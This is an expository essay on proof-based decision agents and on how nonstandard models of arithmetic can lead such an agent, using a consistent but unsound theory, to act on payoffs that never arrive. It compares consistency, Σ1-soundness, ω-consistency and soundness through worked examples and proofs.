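# Nonstandard models and agents that act on provable claims about payoffs

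## Agents that choose by proof, and the arithmetic they rely on

A proof-based agent is an idealised computer program that decides what to do by looking for proofs. It has a formal theory of arithmetic, a description of the world written as another program, and a copy of its own source code. It takes the action for which the theory proves the best payoff. Decision theorists like such agents because what a given agent does in a given world can be stated and proved as a theorem. But the agent depends entirely on its theory, and a theory of arithmetic can be free of contradiction and still prove things that are false of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is especially troublesome for an agent when the theory proves that a payoff arrives at some time, although it does not arrive at any time numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The "time" exists only in what logicians call a nonstandard model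 of the theory. When this can mislead an agent, and what one has to assume about the theory to rule it out, are questions of mathematical logic.

### A small example

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai described what others came to call updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent with access to its own source code picks the output whose logical consequences it prefers, using an unspecified "mathematical intuition" subroutine to work out those consequences. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov replaced the subroutine with formal proof. Slepnev gave an explicit algorithm in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), and Nesov gave a more general account in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010).

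T denotes the theory, A() the agent's program and U() the world's program. Neither program takes input. A() returns a number that stands for an action, and U() returns the payoff. Slepnev's example of a world is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. The agent can take either the second box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). The first box always holds 1,000. The second holds 1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw action 1, and nothing otherwise. A perfect predictor can run the agent's program, so U() calls A() twice, once to determine whether to fill the second box and once to determine which boxes the agent takes.

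The agent goes through all proofs in T up to some fixed length and keeps every theorem of the form A()=a → U()=u. It then picks the theorem with the largest u and returns the matching a. Here T proves that A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and that A()=2 → U()=1,000. Both proofs are easy because they only require evaluating U() with 1 or 2 in place of A(), without looking at how A() works. So the agent returns 1 and gets 1,000,000.

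The agent returns 1, so "A()=2" is false, and a false premise implies anything. "A()=2 → U()=1,000,000,000" is therefore as true as the implication the agent used, but if T is consistent, the agent won't find a proof of it. To see why, suppose T had a proof of A()≠2 short enough to leave room for a few more lines in the search. T would then also prove that action 2 leads to any payoff whatsoever, and the agent would find proofs of enormous payoffs and return 2. But T can prove what a halting program returns by working through its run step by step, so T would also prove A()=2 and be inconsistent. The reason the algorithm works is, as Slepnev put it, "very weird", because the agent's sensible behavior depends on T's consistency, which T itself cannot prove.

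Nesov pointed out that U() is a constant program. Its code alone determines what it returns, and it doesn't take the agent's action as an input. The agent affects the payoff only by making one of the statements "A()=1" and "A()=2" true. This is useful in practice because the predictor might run a quite different program that gives the same output as A(). As long as T proves that the outputs agree, the agent takes the prediction into account without being told where in the world its decision matters.

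Slepnev came to see the length limit as arbitrary, since nothing in the world program determines it. But if the limit is simply dropped, the agent might stop at an implication that is true only because its premise is false. The later version in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which Slepnev credits jointly to Nesov, removes the limit and gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given sentence has a proof in T. It also adds the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action that T proves it will not take.

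In Newcomb's problem, a short calculation gives every payoff, so a consistent theory has little room for error. It has more room for error when the payoff depends on an event with no fixed time, as in "at some step, this machine pays 10". A proof of that sentence guarantees different things depending on what "some" ranges over.

### Peano arithmetic and its models

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms give the basic facts about zero, adding one, addition, and multiplication. They also include induction: if 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that a formula of arithmetic can express, so the list of axioms is infinite, but a computer can check whether a given sentence is on it. From here on, T is any theory that contains PA and has a computable list of axioms.

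A model of T is a structure in which all of T's axioms are true. The intended model of PA is the standard model, which consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with ordinary addition and multiplication. The agent's actual action and payoff are facts about the standard model. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines agents as formulas of arithmetic, and an agent cooperates with another if the corresponding formula holds in the standard model.

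Any sentence that T proves is true in every model of T. Gödel's completeness theorem gives the converse, that any sentence true in every model of T has a proof in T. So if T does not prove a sentence, the sentence is false in some model of T. An agent that acts on theorems therefore acts on what is true in every model of T, including many nonstandard ones.

The proof that other models exist uses the compactness theorem. In the version given in Haase's *Compactness for predicate logic*, a countably infinite set of sentences has a model if and only if every finite subset has one. LibreTexts' *Compactness* shows that this holds because deductions are finite. If the set had no model, one could derive a contradiction from it, and the derivation would use only finitely many of the sentences, so some finite subset would have no model either.

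Now take PA and add a new name, c, with the axioms

c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, c > 3, …

and so on for every ordinary number. Any finite batch of these axioms mentions only finitely many numbers. If the largest is 5,000, one can stay in the standard model and let c be 5,001. So every finite subset has a model, and by compactness the whole list has one. In that model all of PA is true, and yet c is larger than every ordinary number. It is a nonstandard model, and c is a nonstandard element.

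A model of PA that contains one nonstandard element c contains many others. PA proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor, so the model also contains c−1. This is nonstandard too, because adding one to an ordinary number gives an ordinary number. The same argument applies to c−2 and c−3. The model also contains c+1, 2c, and half of c, rounded down if necessary, and these are nonstandard as well. There is no smallest nonstandard element, because its predecessor would also be nonstandard.

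Induction does not rule out nonstandard numbers, even though 0 is ordinary and n+1 is ordinary whenever n is. It applies only to properties that a formula of arithmetic can express, and in a nonstandard model no formula picks out exactly the ordinary numbers. If one did, the induction axiom for that formula would imply that every number in the model is ordinary, including the nonstandard number c. So we cannot repair PA by adding an axiom that restricts numbers to the ordinary ones, because the language of arithmetic cannot express that restriction. It also cannot express "after finitely many steps" in the everyday sense of "finitely many".

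Nonstandard models matter because T does not exclude them, so a proof in T has to hold in them as well. This does not mean that an actual machine might run for c steps. Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that the standard model is the only countable model of PA whose arithmetic a computer could carry out, a theorem that Kaye presents in *Tennenbaum's Theorem*.

### Sorting sentences by their quantifiers

How far a proof can go wrong depends on the form of the sentence it proves. Logicians classify arithmetical sentences by counting how often the quantifiers "some number" and "every number" alternate in front of a condition that a computer can check in bounded time, such as "program p halts within n steps". Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because a single number can code a pair or a longer list.

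| Class | Quantifiers | Example, for a program p |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | some | p halts |
| Π1 | every | p runs forever |
| Σ2 | some, every | p halts on only finitely many inputs |
| Π2 | every, some | p halts on every input |
| Σ3 | some, every, some | p halts on all but finitely many inputs |
| Π3 | every, some, every | p runs forever on infinitely many inputs |

The example in the entry for Π2 belongs there because it means that for every input x there is some number n such that p, started on x, halts within n steps. Negating a sentence swaps "some" and "every", and so swaps Σ and Π. Hetzl (2026), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, proves that the sets definable by Σ1 formulas are exactly the ones whose members a program can list. If a Σ1 sentence is true, a search will eventually confirm it. If it is false, the search runs forever and never shows that the sentence is false.

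"At some step, this machine pays 10" is a Σ1 sentence. T proves every true Σ1 sentence, a property called Σ1-completeness. For example, if p halts after 4,000 steps, T can verify those steps. So if a payoff of this sort arrives, a long enough search will find a proof that it does. But a consistent T may also prove a false Σ1 sentence, and the assumption that it never does is called Σ1-soundness.

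T proves every true Σ1 sentence, so these sentences are true in every model of T. A Σ1 sentence that is false in the standard model may still be true in a nonstandard model, where a nonstandard element is the witness that makes the existence claim true. For example, a program that in fact runs forever can "halt" in such a model, at a step that comes after all the ordinary ones. Conversely, a false Π1 sentence is false in every model of T, but a true one may fail in a nonstandard model.

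### Provability as a statement about numbers

Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can code them as numbers. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the equals sign has the code 5, so the string "0=0" becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹, which is 2,430. A proof is a list of formulas, and the same method codes the list as a single number. A computer can then check whether a number n codes a proof in T of a given sentence φ, and a formula of arithmetic can express this relation.

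The notation □φ stands for the Σ1 sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T", whose witness is the number coding the proof. Con(T) stands for the Π1 sentence "no number codes a proof of 0=1 in T", that is, ¬□(0=1).

Reasoning with □ mostly comes down to three rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces to Martin Löb:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ).
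- T proves □φ → □□φ.

The first follows from Σ1-completeness, since □φ is a true Σ1 sentence whenever φ has a proof. The second holds because joining a proof of φ→ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ. The third takes more work because it requires carrying out the argument for the first inside T.

The list omits □φ → φ, the claim that φ is true if T proves it, because a consistent T cannot prove this for every sentence φ. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then T proves φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent T does not prove Con(T), is the case in which φ is 0=1. T refutes 0=1, so □(0=1) → 0=1 is equivalent in T to Con(T).

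Löb's theorem can also help an agent. Barasz and colleagues describe an agent called FairBot for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Because FairBot cooperates whenever PA proves that its opponent will, PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so the two programs cooperate.

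These theorems imply that □φ can be true in a model even if nobody could ever write down a proof of φ. Let T be PA, and let φ be 0=1. PA is consistent, so it does not prove Con(PA), and Con(PA) is therefore false in some model M of PA. This means □(0=1) is true in M, so some element p of M passes the test for coding a proof of 0=1. For each ordinary number n, a mechanical check shows that n does not code such a proof. PA proves the result of each check, so the result also holds in M. Therefore p is not an ordinary number, and it is greater than all of them.

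In M, p meets every condition for coding a proof of 0=1: it has a first line and a last line, the last line is 0=1, and every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines. But the length of this "proof", written out in a finite alphabet, is a nonstandard number, so someone who read it from the start one symbol at a time would never reach the end. □φ requires only that some element meet the conditions for coding a proof of φ, and it cannot require that element to be standard. If φ does have a real proof, □φ is true in every model.

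We can even add the false sentence ¬Con(PA) to PA as an axiom. Call the resulting theory T, an example that Schwarz sets as an exercise. T is consistent because M is a model of it. It proves that some number codes a proof of 0=1 in PA, but it also proves of each standard number that it is not such a number, so all models of T are nonstandard. Since T also contains PA and has a computable list of axioms, a proof-based agent could use it as its theory.

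## How a payoff can provably exist and never arrive

A proof-based agent could reason forever from PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA) without deriving a contradiction. It could still lose money by doing so, as a simple choice between two actions shows.

An agent has two actions. Action 1 is to take 5 for certain. Action 2 is to start a search machine and collect whatever it pays. The machine goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on, one per step, and checks whether each codes a proof of 0=1 in PA. If it finds one, it pays 10 and stops. PA is consistent, so the machine runs forever and pays nothing. The agent does better to take the 5.

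The world program U() returns 5 if A()=1. If A()=2, it runs the search machine and returns 10 once the machine pays. The agent starts the machine if T proves that this leads to more than 5, and otherwise takes 5. An oracle tells the agent whether the proof exists. The agent has no chicken rule, so its choice depends only on the payoff.

### A consistent theory that proves the machine pays

Let T be PA plus ¬Con(PA), which is consistent because it has a model. In *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls T a "self-hating theory" and argues for its consistency without using models. If T were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

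T proves in a few lines that the machine pays at some step. The axiom ¬Con(PA) means that some number codes a proof of 0=1 in PA. By induction, the machine reaches every number unless it stops earlier, and it stops earlier only if it has already found such a proof. Either way it pays 10, so T proves A()=2 → U()=10.

T also proves that the machine has not paid by step 1,000. The machine really does check those numbers without finding anything, and T can reproduce the checks one by one. The same goes for step 1,000,000, with a longer proof, and for every other ordinary number. So all of the following are theorems of T:

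- The machine pays at some step.
- The machine has not paid by step 0.
- The machine has not paid by step 1.
- The machine has not paid by step 2.

The list continues through all the ordinary numbers. Logicians call a theory with such a list of theorems ω-inconsistent, but the list doesn't make T inconsistent. A proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of these theorems. If the largest step in those theorems is 1,000,000, they are consistent with the machine paying later.

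Yan Sheng notes on a mathematics blog that for each standard number n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0=1. This gives infinitely many theorems, one per number, but not the single theorem "for every n, the machine has not paid by step n", which T refutes. The theorems about separate steps form what *Provability of Consistency* (2026) calls a "serial property", an infinite sequence of formulas that a simple kind of program can list. PA and T have no general rule for inferring, from all the formulas in such a sequence, the one sentence that sums them up.

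Aaronson imagines asking the axioms about X, the number that supposedly codes the contradiction. If he asks whether X is greater than 10 to the power 500,000, the answer is yes, because otherwise one could find X by trying all the smaller numbers. But he never gets an answer when he asks which ordinary positive integer X is. He can also ask about X+1, which is another fictitious number, and the questioning never produces a contradiction.

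In every model of T, the machine pays at a nonstandard step. As Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* explains for programs of this kind, the machine is still running after any finite number of steps, so nobody watching an actual machine will see it pay.

The agent finds the proof of A()=2 → U()=10, gives up the 5 and waits forever.

Letting the agent change its mind would not help. Suppose the 5 stays on offer and the agent can stop the machine at any step to take it. After a million steps, or a billion, T proves that the machine has not paid yet and still proves that it will, so the agent's test gives the same result as at the start. In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Aaronson makes the general point that no amount of looking can rule out a false claim that a proof exists somewhere. But checking can rule out a false claim with a deadline. If T proved that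 the machine pays by step 1,000, T would be inconsistent, because it also proves the correct result of the first thousand checks.

Few people would choose ¬Con(PA) as an axiom, but the same problem arises with any consistent theory that proves some program p halts when p in fact runs forever. One can build a machine that runs p and pays 10 when p halts, and an agent using that theory will prefer this machine to a certain 5, even though it will never pay. Searching the theory for contradictions won't reveal the problem, because there are none.

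### "Some payoff" and a named payoff

"T proves that starting the machine leads to more than 5" can mean two things, depending on whether "some" comes inside or outside the provability sign □:

- Unnamed-payoff rule: start the machine if □(A()=2 → some u above 5 is the payoff).
- Named-payoff rule: start the machine if, for some number u above 5, □(A()=2 → U()=u).

Under the unnamed-payoff rule, the agent needs only a proof that a good payoff exists, even if T doesn't settle which payoff it is. Under the named-payoff rule, it needs a proof about a particular ordinary number, written as a numeral. Whenever the agent would act under the named-payoff rule, it would also act under the unnamed-payoff rule, because T can derive "some payoff above 5 results" from "the payoff is 10". But the agent can have enough proof to act under the unnamed-payoff rule without having enough to act under the named-payoff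 rule.

The published agents look for proofs that give each payoff as a specific value. For each action a, Slepnev's agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* looks for a value u such that T proves A()=a → U()=u. Benson-Tilsen (2014) restates the rule in the same form. The agent in Nisan's *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012) is a formula of PA that chooses between C and D. Apart from its chicken rule, this agent picks C if PA proves, for some numbers u > v, that C yields u and D yields v. Otherwise it picks D.

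One commenter objected that a quantifier outside the provability sign cannot bind variables in the formula inside it, because only the formula's code number appears there. Nisan replied that the line was shorthand. The full version uses a function that substitutes the numerals for a and b into the coded formula, so "some a and b" can stay outside the provability sign. At the end of the post, Nisan asks, without answering, what would happen if "some a and b" moved inside, so that the agent needed only a proof that a suitable pair exists.

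The change would help the agent in some cases. Suppose the theory is PA, and action 2 pays 20 at once if PA is consistent and 10 if it is not. A program that searched PA's proofs for a contradiction would never finish computing this payoff, but Nisan's setting only requires that a formula define it. PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so it can't prove which amount action 2 pays. It does prove that the payoff is either 10 or 20, and both are better than 5. An agent using the unnamed-payoff rule therefore takes action 2 and gets 20.

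An agent with the named-payoff rule takes the 5. Suppose PA proved A()=2 → U()=20. The agent would then take action 2. This choice amounts to the existence of a proof, which is a Σ1 fact, so PA would also prove A()=2. PA would then prove U()=20 and hence Con(PA), which is impossible. By the same reasoning, a proof of A()=2 → U()=10 would give PA a proof of ¬Con(PA), and a proof for any other payoff would make PA inconsistent. The agent therefore can't find a proof that action 2 yields any specific payoff.

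Slepnev's agent does even worse here. It requires a named payoff for every action, and if one is missing, it is instructed to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair." A commenter suggested counting an action as worth 0 if its payoff has no proof. Slepnev agreed that this rule would work, but was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in worlds where some actions have no provable payoff. The 10-or-20 case supports his concern, because the amended agent would assign a value of 0 to an action guaranteed to pay at least 10.

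In a comment on Nisan's post, AlexMennen proposed naming a threshold instead of the payoffs. The agent picks C if there is a number a such that PA proves that C yields at least a and D yields at most a. In the 10-or-20 case, a = 10 works, so an agent using this rule to compare action 2 with the certain 5 takes action 2. "Some" is still outside □, but it now applies to the threshold, so the payoff itself can remain unknown.

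Naming the payoff does protect the agent against one kind of nonstandard witness. Let T again be PA plus ¬Con(PA), and change the search machine so that it pays the number it finds instead of 10. If the number 7,000 coded a proof of 0=1, the machine would pay 7,000. T proves that a started machine pays something. T also proves that the amount is above 5, because it proves that none of the numbers from 0 to 5 codes such a proof. Under either the unnamed-payoff rule or AlexMennen's threshold, the agent starts the machine and gets nothing.

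The named-payoff rule avoids this problem. For each ordinary number u, T proves that a started machine does not pay u. If T also proved A()=2 → U()=u for one of these numbers, T would prove A()≠2. But the agent would act on the proved payoff and take action 2, T would prove that too, and T would be inconsistent. Since T is consistent, it proves no named payoff for action 2, and the agent keeps its 5. In every model of T, the machine's payoff is a nonstandard number, which has no numeral.

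### The hidden halting time

The original search machine pays exactly 10, and T proves A()=2 → U()=10. Because 10 is a standard number, an agent following the named-payoff rule still starts the machine and loses its 5.

The trouble is that "U()=10" also asserts that the program U() finishes. Written out in arithmetic, the sentence is "some number s codes a complete run of the program U() that ends with the output 10". It has its own "some", whose witness is the run. The named-payoff rule moves the quantifier over u outside □ but leaves the quantifier over s inside. In every model of T, the payoff is the ordinary number 10, but the run that produces it has nonstandard length.

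The halting time can be described, even though no numeral names it. T proves that if any step satisfies a condition expressible in arithmetic, there is a first such step. So "the first step at which the search machine pays" picks out exactly one element in every model of T. But for each ordinary number n, T also proves that the first paying step is not n, so the description doesn't pick out a number that anyone could count to.

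The same problem arises if formulas replace programs. In Nisan's setting a payoff function must always have a value, so even a machine that runs forever needs a payoff. One can define the payoff as 10 if the machine pays at some step and 0 if it never does. T then proves that the payoff is 10, but the actual payoff is 0. Nisan lists as an open question how the agent would fare with theories other than PA. With PA plus ¬Con(PA), at least, a proof that the payoff has a particular value does not guarantee that the agent gets it.

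If the agent also had to give a deadline for the payoff, T would have to prove a claim such as "U() returns 10 within 5,000 steps". A computer can check that claim by running the program for 5,000 steps, and a consistent T cannot prove it if it is false. However, the deadline excludes payoffs that arrive later.

### When nonstandard models do no harm

PA has nonstandard models too, and in some of them the search machine pays 10. An agent that uses PA still takes the 5, because PA does not prove that the machine pays. A theorem of PA has to be true in all of PA's models, including the ordinary numbers, and the machine never pays there.

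The same reasoning works for any theory T. If the ordinary numbers satisfy T's axioms, no theorem of T is false, whatever other models T has. A theorem must hold in every model, so further models can only reduce the number of theorems.

Adding an axiom to PA removes models. Con(PA) removes the models in which the search machine pays, while ¬Con(PA) removes those in which it doesn't, including the standard model. PA plus ¬Con(PA) misleads the agent because all its models are nonstandard.

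In *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* (2011), Slepnev uses the standard model to show that an oracle for provability in PA can also decide which programs halt. Given a program, one asks the oracle whether PA proves that the program halts after some number of steps. If the oracle answers yes, the sentence is true of the ordinary numbers, because they are a model of PA, so the program really halts. If the oracle answers no, the program runs forever, because if it halted, PA would prove that it does.

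If PA is replaced with PA plus ¬Con(PA), only half of this argument holds. A "no" still means that the program runs forever, because the theory contains PA and so proves every true halting claim. A "yes" is no longer reliable, and for the search machine it is wrong. A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument requires only the theory's Σ1 theorems to be true, a property called Σ1-soundness, rather than everything the theory proves.

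All of this assumes a definite structure of ordinary numbers. Slepnev acknowledged in the same discussion that the post had assumed this without saying so. Yan Sheng relays the mathematician John Baez's question of what the standard model is. One answer uses second-order arithmetic, in which induction covers every set of numbers, not only the sets that a formula can define. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, proves that second-order arithmetic has just one model, apart from differences in labelling. But if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent", and a model of that theory has nonstandard elements in its version of the ordinary numbers. So what the definition picks out depends on the model of set theory, and it may not be the ordinary numbers. This is a gap in the foundations, but it gives the agent no reason to start the search machine. The agent wants a payment after a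 number of steps that a machine could actually run through, and a nonstandard number is not one of those on any account.

### False, missing and misleading theorems

The agent with the search machine loses its 5 because it acts on a false theorem. T proves that a started machine pays 10, so the agent starts the machine, but the machine does not pay. This can happen only if T is unsound, meaning that the ordinary numbers do not satisfy it.

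An agent can also lose because its theory can't prove a true claim about a payoff. Suppose action 2 pays 10 at once if the search machine would run forever, and nothing otherwise. The payoff is in fact 10, but PA has nonstandard models in which the machine stops. PA therefore doesn't prove that the payoff is 10, and an agent that uses PA takes 5 instead. Similarly, the payoff in the 10-or-20 case is 20, but PA doesn't prove it. Here PA's nonstandard models do cause the loss, even though everything PA proves is true. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom makes both payoffs provable. It doesn't supply every missing theorem, because by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem every consistent T leaves some arithmetical sentences undecided. How much the agent loses depends on what it does when it finds no proof. If it can take a certain 5, it loses only the difference between 5 and the payoff it missed.

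Finally, a true theorem can still mislead the agent about an action it does not take. Suppose T proves A()=1 → U()=0, so the agent rejects action 1 and takes action 2. Then A()=1 is false, which makes the implication true whatever payoff action 1 would have given, even 5. This involves no nonstandard witness. The implication is true of the ordinary numbers, so T can prove it and still be sound.

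## Consistency, Σ1-soundness, ω-consistency and soundness compared

If T is sound, the agent never starts the search machine. But soundness covers every sentence of arithmetic, and the agent acts on only a few fairly simple kinds. Consistency is too weak, since PA plus ¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves a false sentence. Σ1-soundness and ω-consistency are between consistency and soundness in strength, and which of them an agent needs depends on the quantifiers in the claims it acts on.

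### The four definitions

T refutes a sentence if it proves the sentence's negation. The four assumptions are then:

- T is consistent if it does not prove 0=1.
- T is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence that it proves is true of the ordinary numbers.
- T is ω-consistent if there is no formula P for which T proves "some number has property P" and also refutes "n has property P" for each ordinary number n.
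- T is sound if every sentence that it proves is true of the ordinary numbers.

Gödel introduced ω-consistency in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions* (1931) to prove the first incompleteness theorem. The informal sketch that opens the paper assumes that every provable sentence is true. Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, point out that Gödel's official proof replaces this assumption with one that he called "purely formal and much weaker". ω-consistency is formal because its definition refers only to what T proves, not to truth.

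Σ1-soundness also has a formal version, called 1-consistency. Georg Kreisel defined it by restricting P in the definition of ω-consistency to properties that a computer can check in bounded time. *1-Consistency and the Diamond* (Boolos, 1985) compares it with consistency and ω-consistency. 1-consistency is equivalent to Σ1-soundness. Suppose T proves a false Σ1 sentence, "some number passes this check". No ordinary number passes, and T proves the result of the check for each one, so T refutes every instance and is not 1-consistent. Conversely, suppose T is not 1-consistent, so that it proves "some number passes" and refutes each instance. If T is consistent, no ordinary number passes, because T would then prove an instance that it also refutes, so the Σ1 sentence is false. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including false Σ1 sentences.

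1-consistency is ω-consistency restricted to fewer formulas, so every ω-consistent theory is Σ1-sound. Every Σ1-sound theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that the search machine pays.

### What consistency and Σ1-soundness guarantee

Suppose T proves that a machine never pays, but the machine pays at step 4,000. T also proves the outcome of those 4,000 steps, so T is inconsistent. The same argument works for any Π1 sentence, which has the form "every number passes this check". If the sentence is false, some ordinary number fails the check, and T proves that it fails. So if T is consistent, every Π1 sentence it proves is true. This holds even for PA + ¬Con(PA), so if that theory proves that a program runs forever, the program does run forever.

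Σ1-soundness covers proofs of halting by definition, and it also covers proofs of repeated payment. Suppose a machine runs in rounds and T proves the Π2 sentence "for every round r, there is a step at which the machine pays for round r". Then for each ordinary number n, T proves the Σ1 sentence "there is a step at which the machine pays for round n". If T is Σ1-sound, all of these Σ1 sentences are true, and so the Π2 sentence is true.

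Putting "every" in front of a sentence adds no risk of proving something false, because a proof about all numbers gives a proof about each standard number. In *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) call a theory Γ-sound if all its theorems in the class Γ are true, and they note that Σn-soundness is generally equivalent to Πn+1-soundness. Putting "some" in front does add risk, because the witness may be nonstandard.

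Agents look for proofs of implications such as A()=2 → U()=10. When A() and U() are programs, both halves are Σ1 sentences. Suppose a Σ1-sound T proves σ → τ, where σ and τ are Σ1. If σ is true, then T proves σ by Σ1-completeness, so T proves τ, and τ is true. If σ is false, the implication is true. So an agent that takes action 2 because a Σ1-sound theory proves A()=2 → U()=10 will get 10. For PA plus ¬Con(PA), the argument fails at the step from "T proves τ" to "τ is true".

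This extends to every sentence built from Σ1 sentences with "and", "or" and "not". By propositional logic, any such sentence is equivalent to a conjunction of implications, each from a conjunction of Σ1 sentences to a disjunction of Σ1 sentences. Conjunctions and disjunctions of Σ1 sentences are also Σ1, so each implication has the form σ → τ. If T proves the original sentence, it proves each implication, so all the implications are true and so is the original sentence.

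Analyzing agents with an oracle requires this wider result, because such an agent may take action 2 if a certain proof exists and action 1 if it doesn't. A()=2 is then a Σ1 sentence, and A()=1 is the negation of one. Boolos notes that the 1-consistency of PA even settles the truth value of every sentence built from 0=1 with "and", "or", "not" and □.

### What ω-consistency adds

Some machines charge fines instead of making payments. Suppose T proves that the fines eventually stop, meaning that there is a round N such that the machine charges no fine in round N or later. This is a Σ2 sentence because it has the form "there is an N such that for every n ≥ N, the machine charges no fine in round n". Suppose also that the sentence is false, so the machine charges infinitely many fines.

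For each ordinary N, T can then refute "no fine comes in round N or later" with a proof that traces the machine's run up to the first fine from round N on. So T proves that some N has this property but refutes it for N=0, N=1, N=2 and so on, which makes T ω-inconsistent. Therefore, if T is ω-consistent and proves that the fines stop, they stop.

A solutions sheet from the University of Oxford's *Gödel Incompleteness Theorems* course gives the general proof that an ω-consistent theory is Σ2-sound. Suppose T proves a false sentence of the form "some x is such that every y passes check C(x,y)". Then for each ordinary number n, some y fails C(n,y). This is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves it and thereby refutes the claim that n is a suitable x. Since T does this for every n while also proving that a suitable x exists, T is ω-inconsistent. An ω-consistent theory is also Π3-sound, because if it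 proves a Π3 sentence, it proves each Σ2 instance of that sentence, and Σ2-soundness makes every instance true.

Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, gives a different proof that ω-consistent theories are Π3-sound. The first step shows that an ω-consistent theory stays ω-consistent when any true Σ3 sentence is added as an axiom. If such a theory proved a false Π3 sentence, the negation would be a true Σ3 sentence, and adding it would make the theory inconsistent, which the first step rules out.

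These proofs need only Σ1-completeness and don't use induction. Smith (2009), in *Back to Basics*, proves Σ1-completeness for Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory with the basic facts about addition and multiplication but no induction axioms.

The Oxford argument does not extend to Σ3 sentences, which have the form "for some x, for every y, for some z". If such a sentence is false, then each ordinary number n fails as a value for x because some y has no suitable z, which is a Σ2 fact. T proves all true Σ1 sentences but not all true Σ2 sentences, so for some n it may not prove that n fails. In that case the definition of ω-inconsistency does not apply.

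Soundness implies ω-consistency directly. If T is sound and proves "some number has property P", then some ordinary number n really has P, and a sound theory cannot refute that. The implications line up as follows:

soundness → ω-consistency → Σ2-soundness → Σ1-soundness → consistency

None of the arrows can be reversed.

### A consistent theory that is not Σ1-sound

PA plus ¬Con(PA) is consistent and proves the false Σ1 sentence that the search machine pays. Gödel gave the first example of this kind in 1931, for a system stronger than PA. He constructed a Π1 sentence G that the system proves to be equivalent to G's own unprovability. If the system is consistent, it does not prove G, so adding ¬G creates no contradiction. But ¬G implies that some number codes a proof of G, while the system proves of each standard number that it does not code one. The extended system is therefore consistent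 but not ω-consistent. Gödel added in a footnote that the example depends on the original system being consistent.

A computer can check whether a number codes a proof of G, so the extended system is not even Σ1-sound. Finding a theory that fails at a higher level while all its halting claims are true requires a different axiom.

### A Σ1-sound theory that is not ω-consistent

Let S be the sentence "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence", and let T be PA plus S. PA is sound, so S is false, but T is still Σ1-sound.

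A theory is Σ1-sound exactly when it is consistent with each true Π1 sentence. The proof uses this characterization, which Boolos calls well known. If a theory proves a false Σ1 sentence, it is inconsistent with that sentence's negation, which is a true Π1 sentence. Conversely, if a theory is inconsistent with a true Π1 sentence, it proves that sentence's negation, which is a false Σ1 sentence.

Now suppose that T is not Σ1-sound. Then some true Π1 sentence π is inconsistent with PA plus S, which means that PA plus π proves ¬S, the statement that PA is Σ1-sound. The following argument can then be carried out inside PA plus π:

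1. Suppose PA refutes π.
2. Then PA proves ¬π, which is a Σ1 sentence.
3. PA is Σ1-sound, so ¬π is true.
4. But π is an axiom, so this is a contradiction. PA does not refute π, and PA plus π is consistent.

So PA plus π proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem means that it is inconsistent. But all its axioms are true, so it is consistent. The supposition was therefore wrong, and T is Σ1-sound. Boolos derives the same result from a more general one, a version of Löb's theorem for sentences provable from PA and a true Π1 sentence.

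An agent that uses T would not start the search machine. If T proved A()=2 → U()=10, the agent would start it, and since T is Σ1-sound, the machine would have to pay, which it never does.

Fines are different. Suppose a machine goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, looking for a PA proof of a false Σ1 sentence. If a number does not code a PA proof of any Σ1 sentence, the machine drops it. If it does, the machine searches for a witness to the sentence and drops the number once it finds one. The machine charges the agent 1 for each number it drops.

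Every Σ1 sentence that PA proves has an ordinary witness, so the machine eventually drops every number, and the fines never stop. But the axiom S implies that some number codes a proof of a Σ1 sentence without a witness, so the machine could never drop or move past that number. T therefore proves that the fines stop after some round, and an agent that starts the machine because of this proof pays fines forever.

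For each standard round N, T also proves that another fine comes after round N, because it proves the result of running the machine up to that fine. T is therefore ω-inconsistent. In every model of T, the last fine comes in a nonstandard round.

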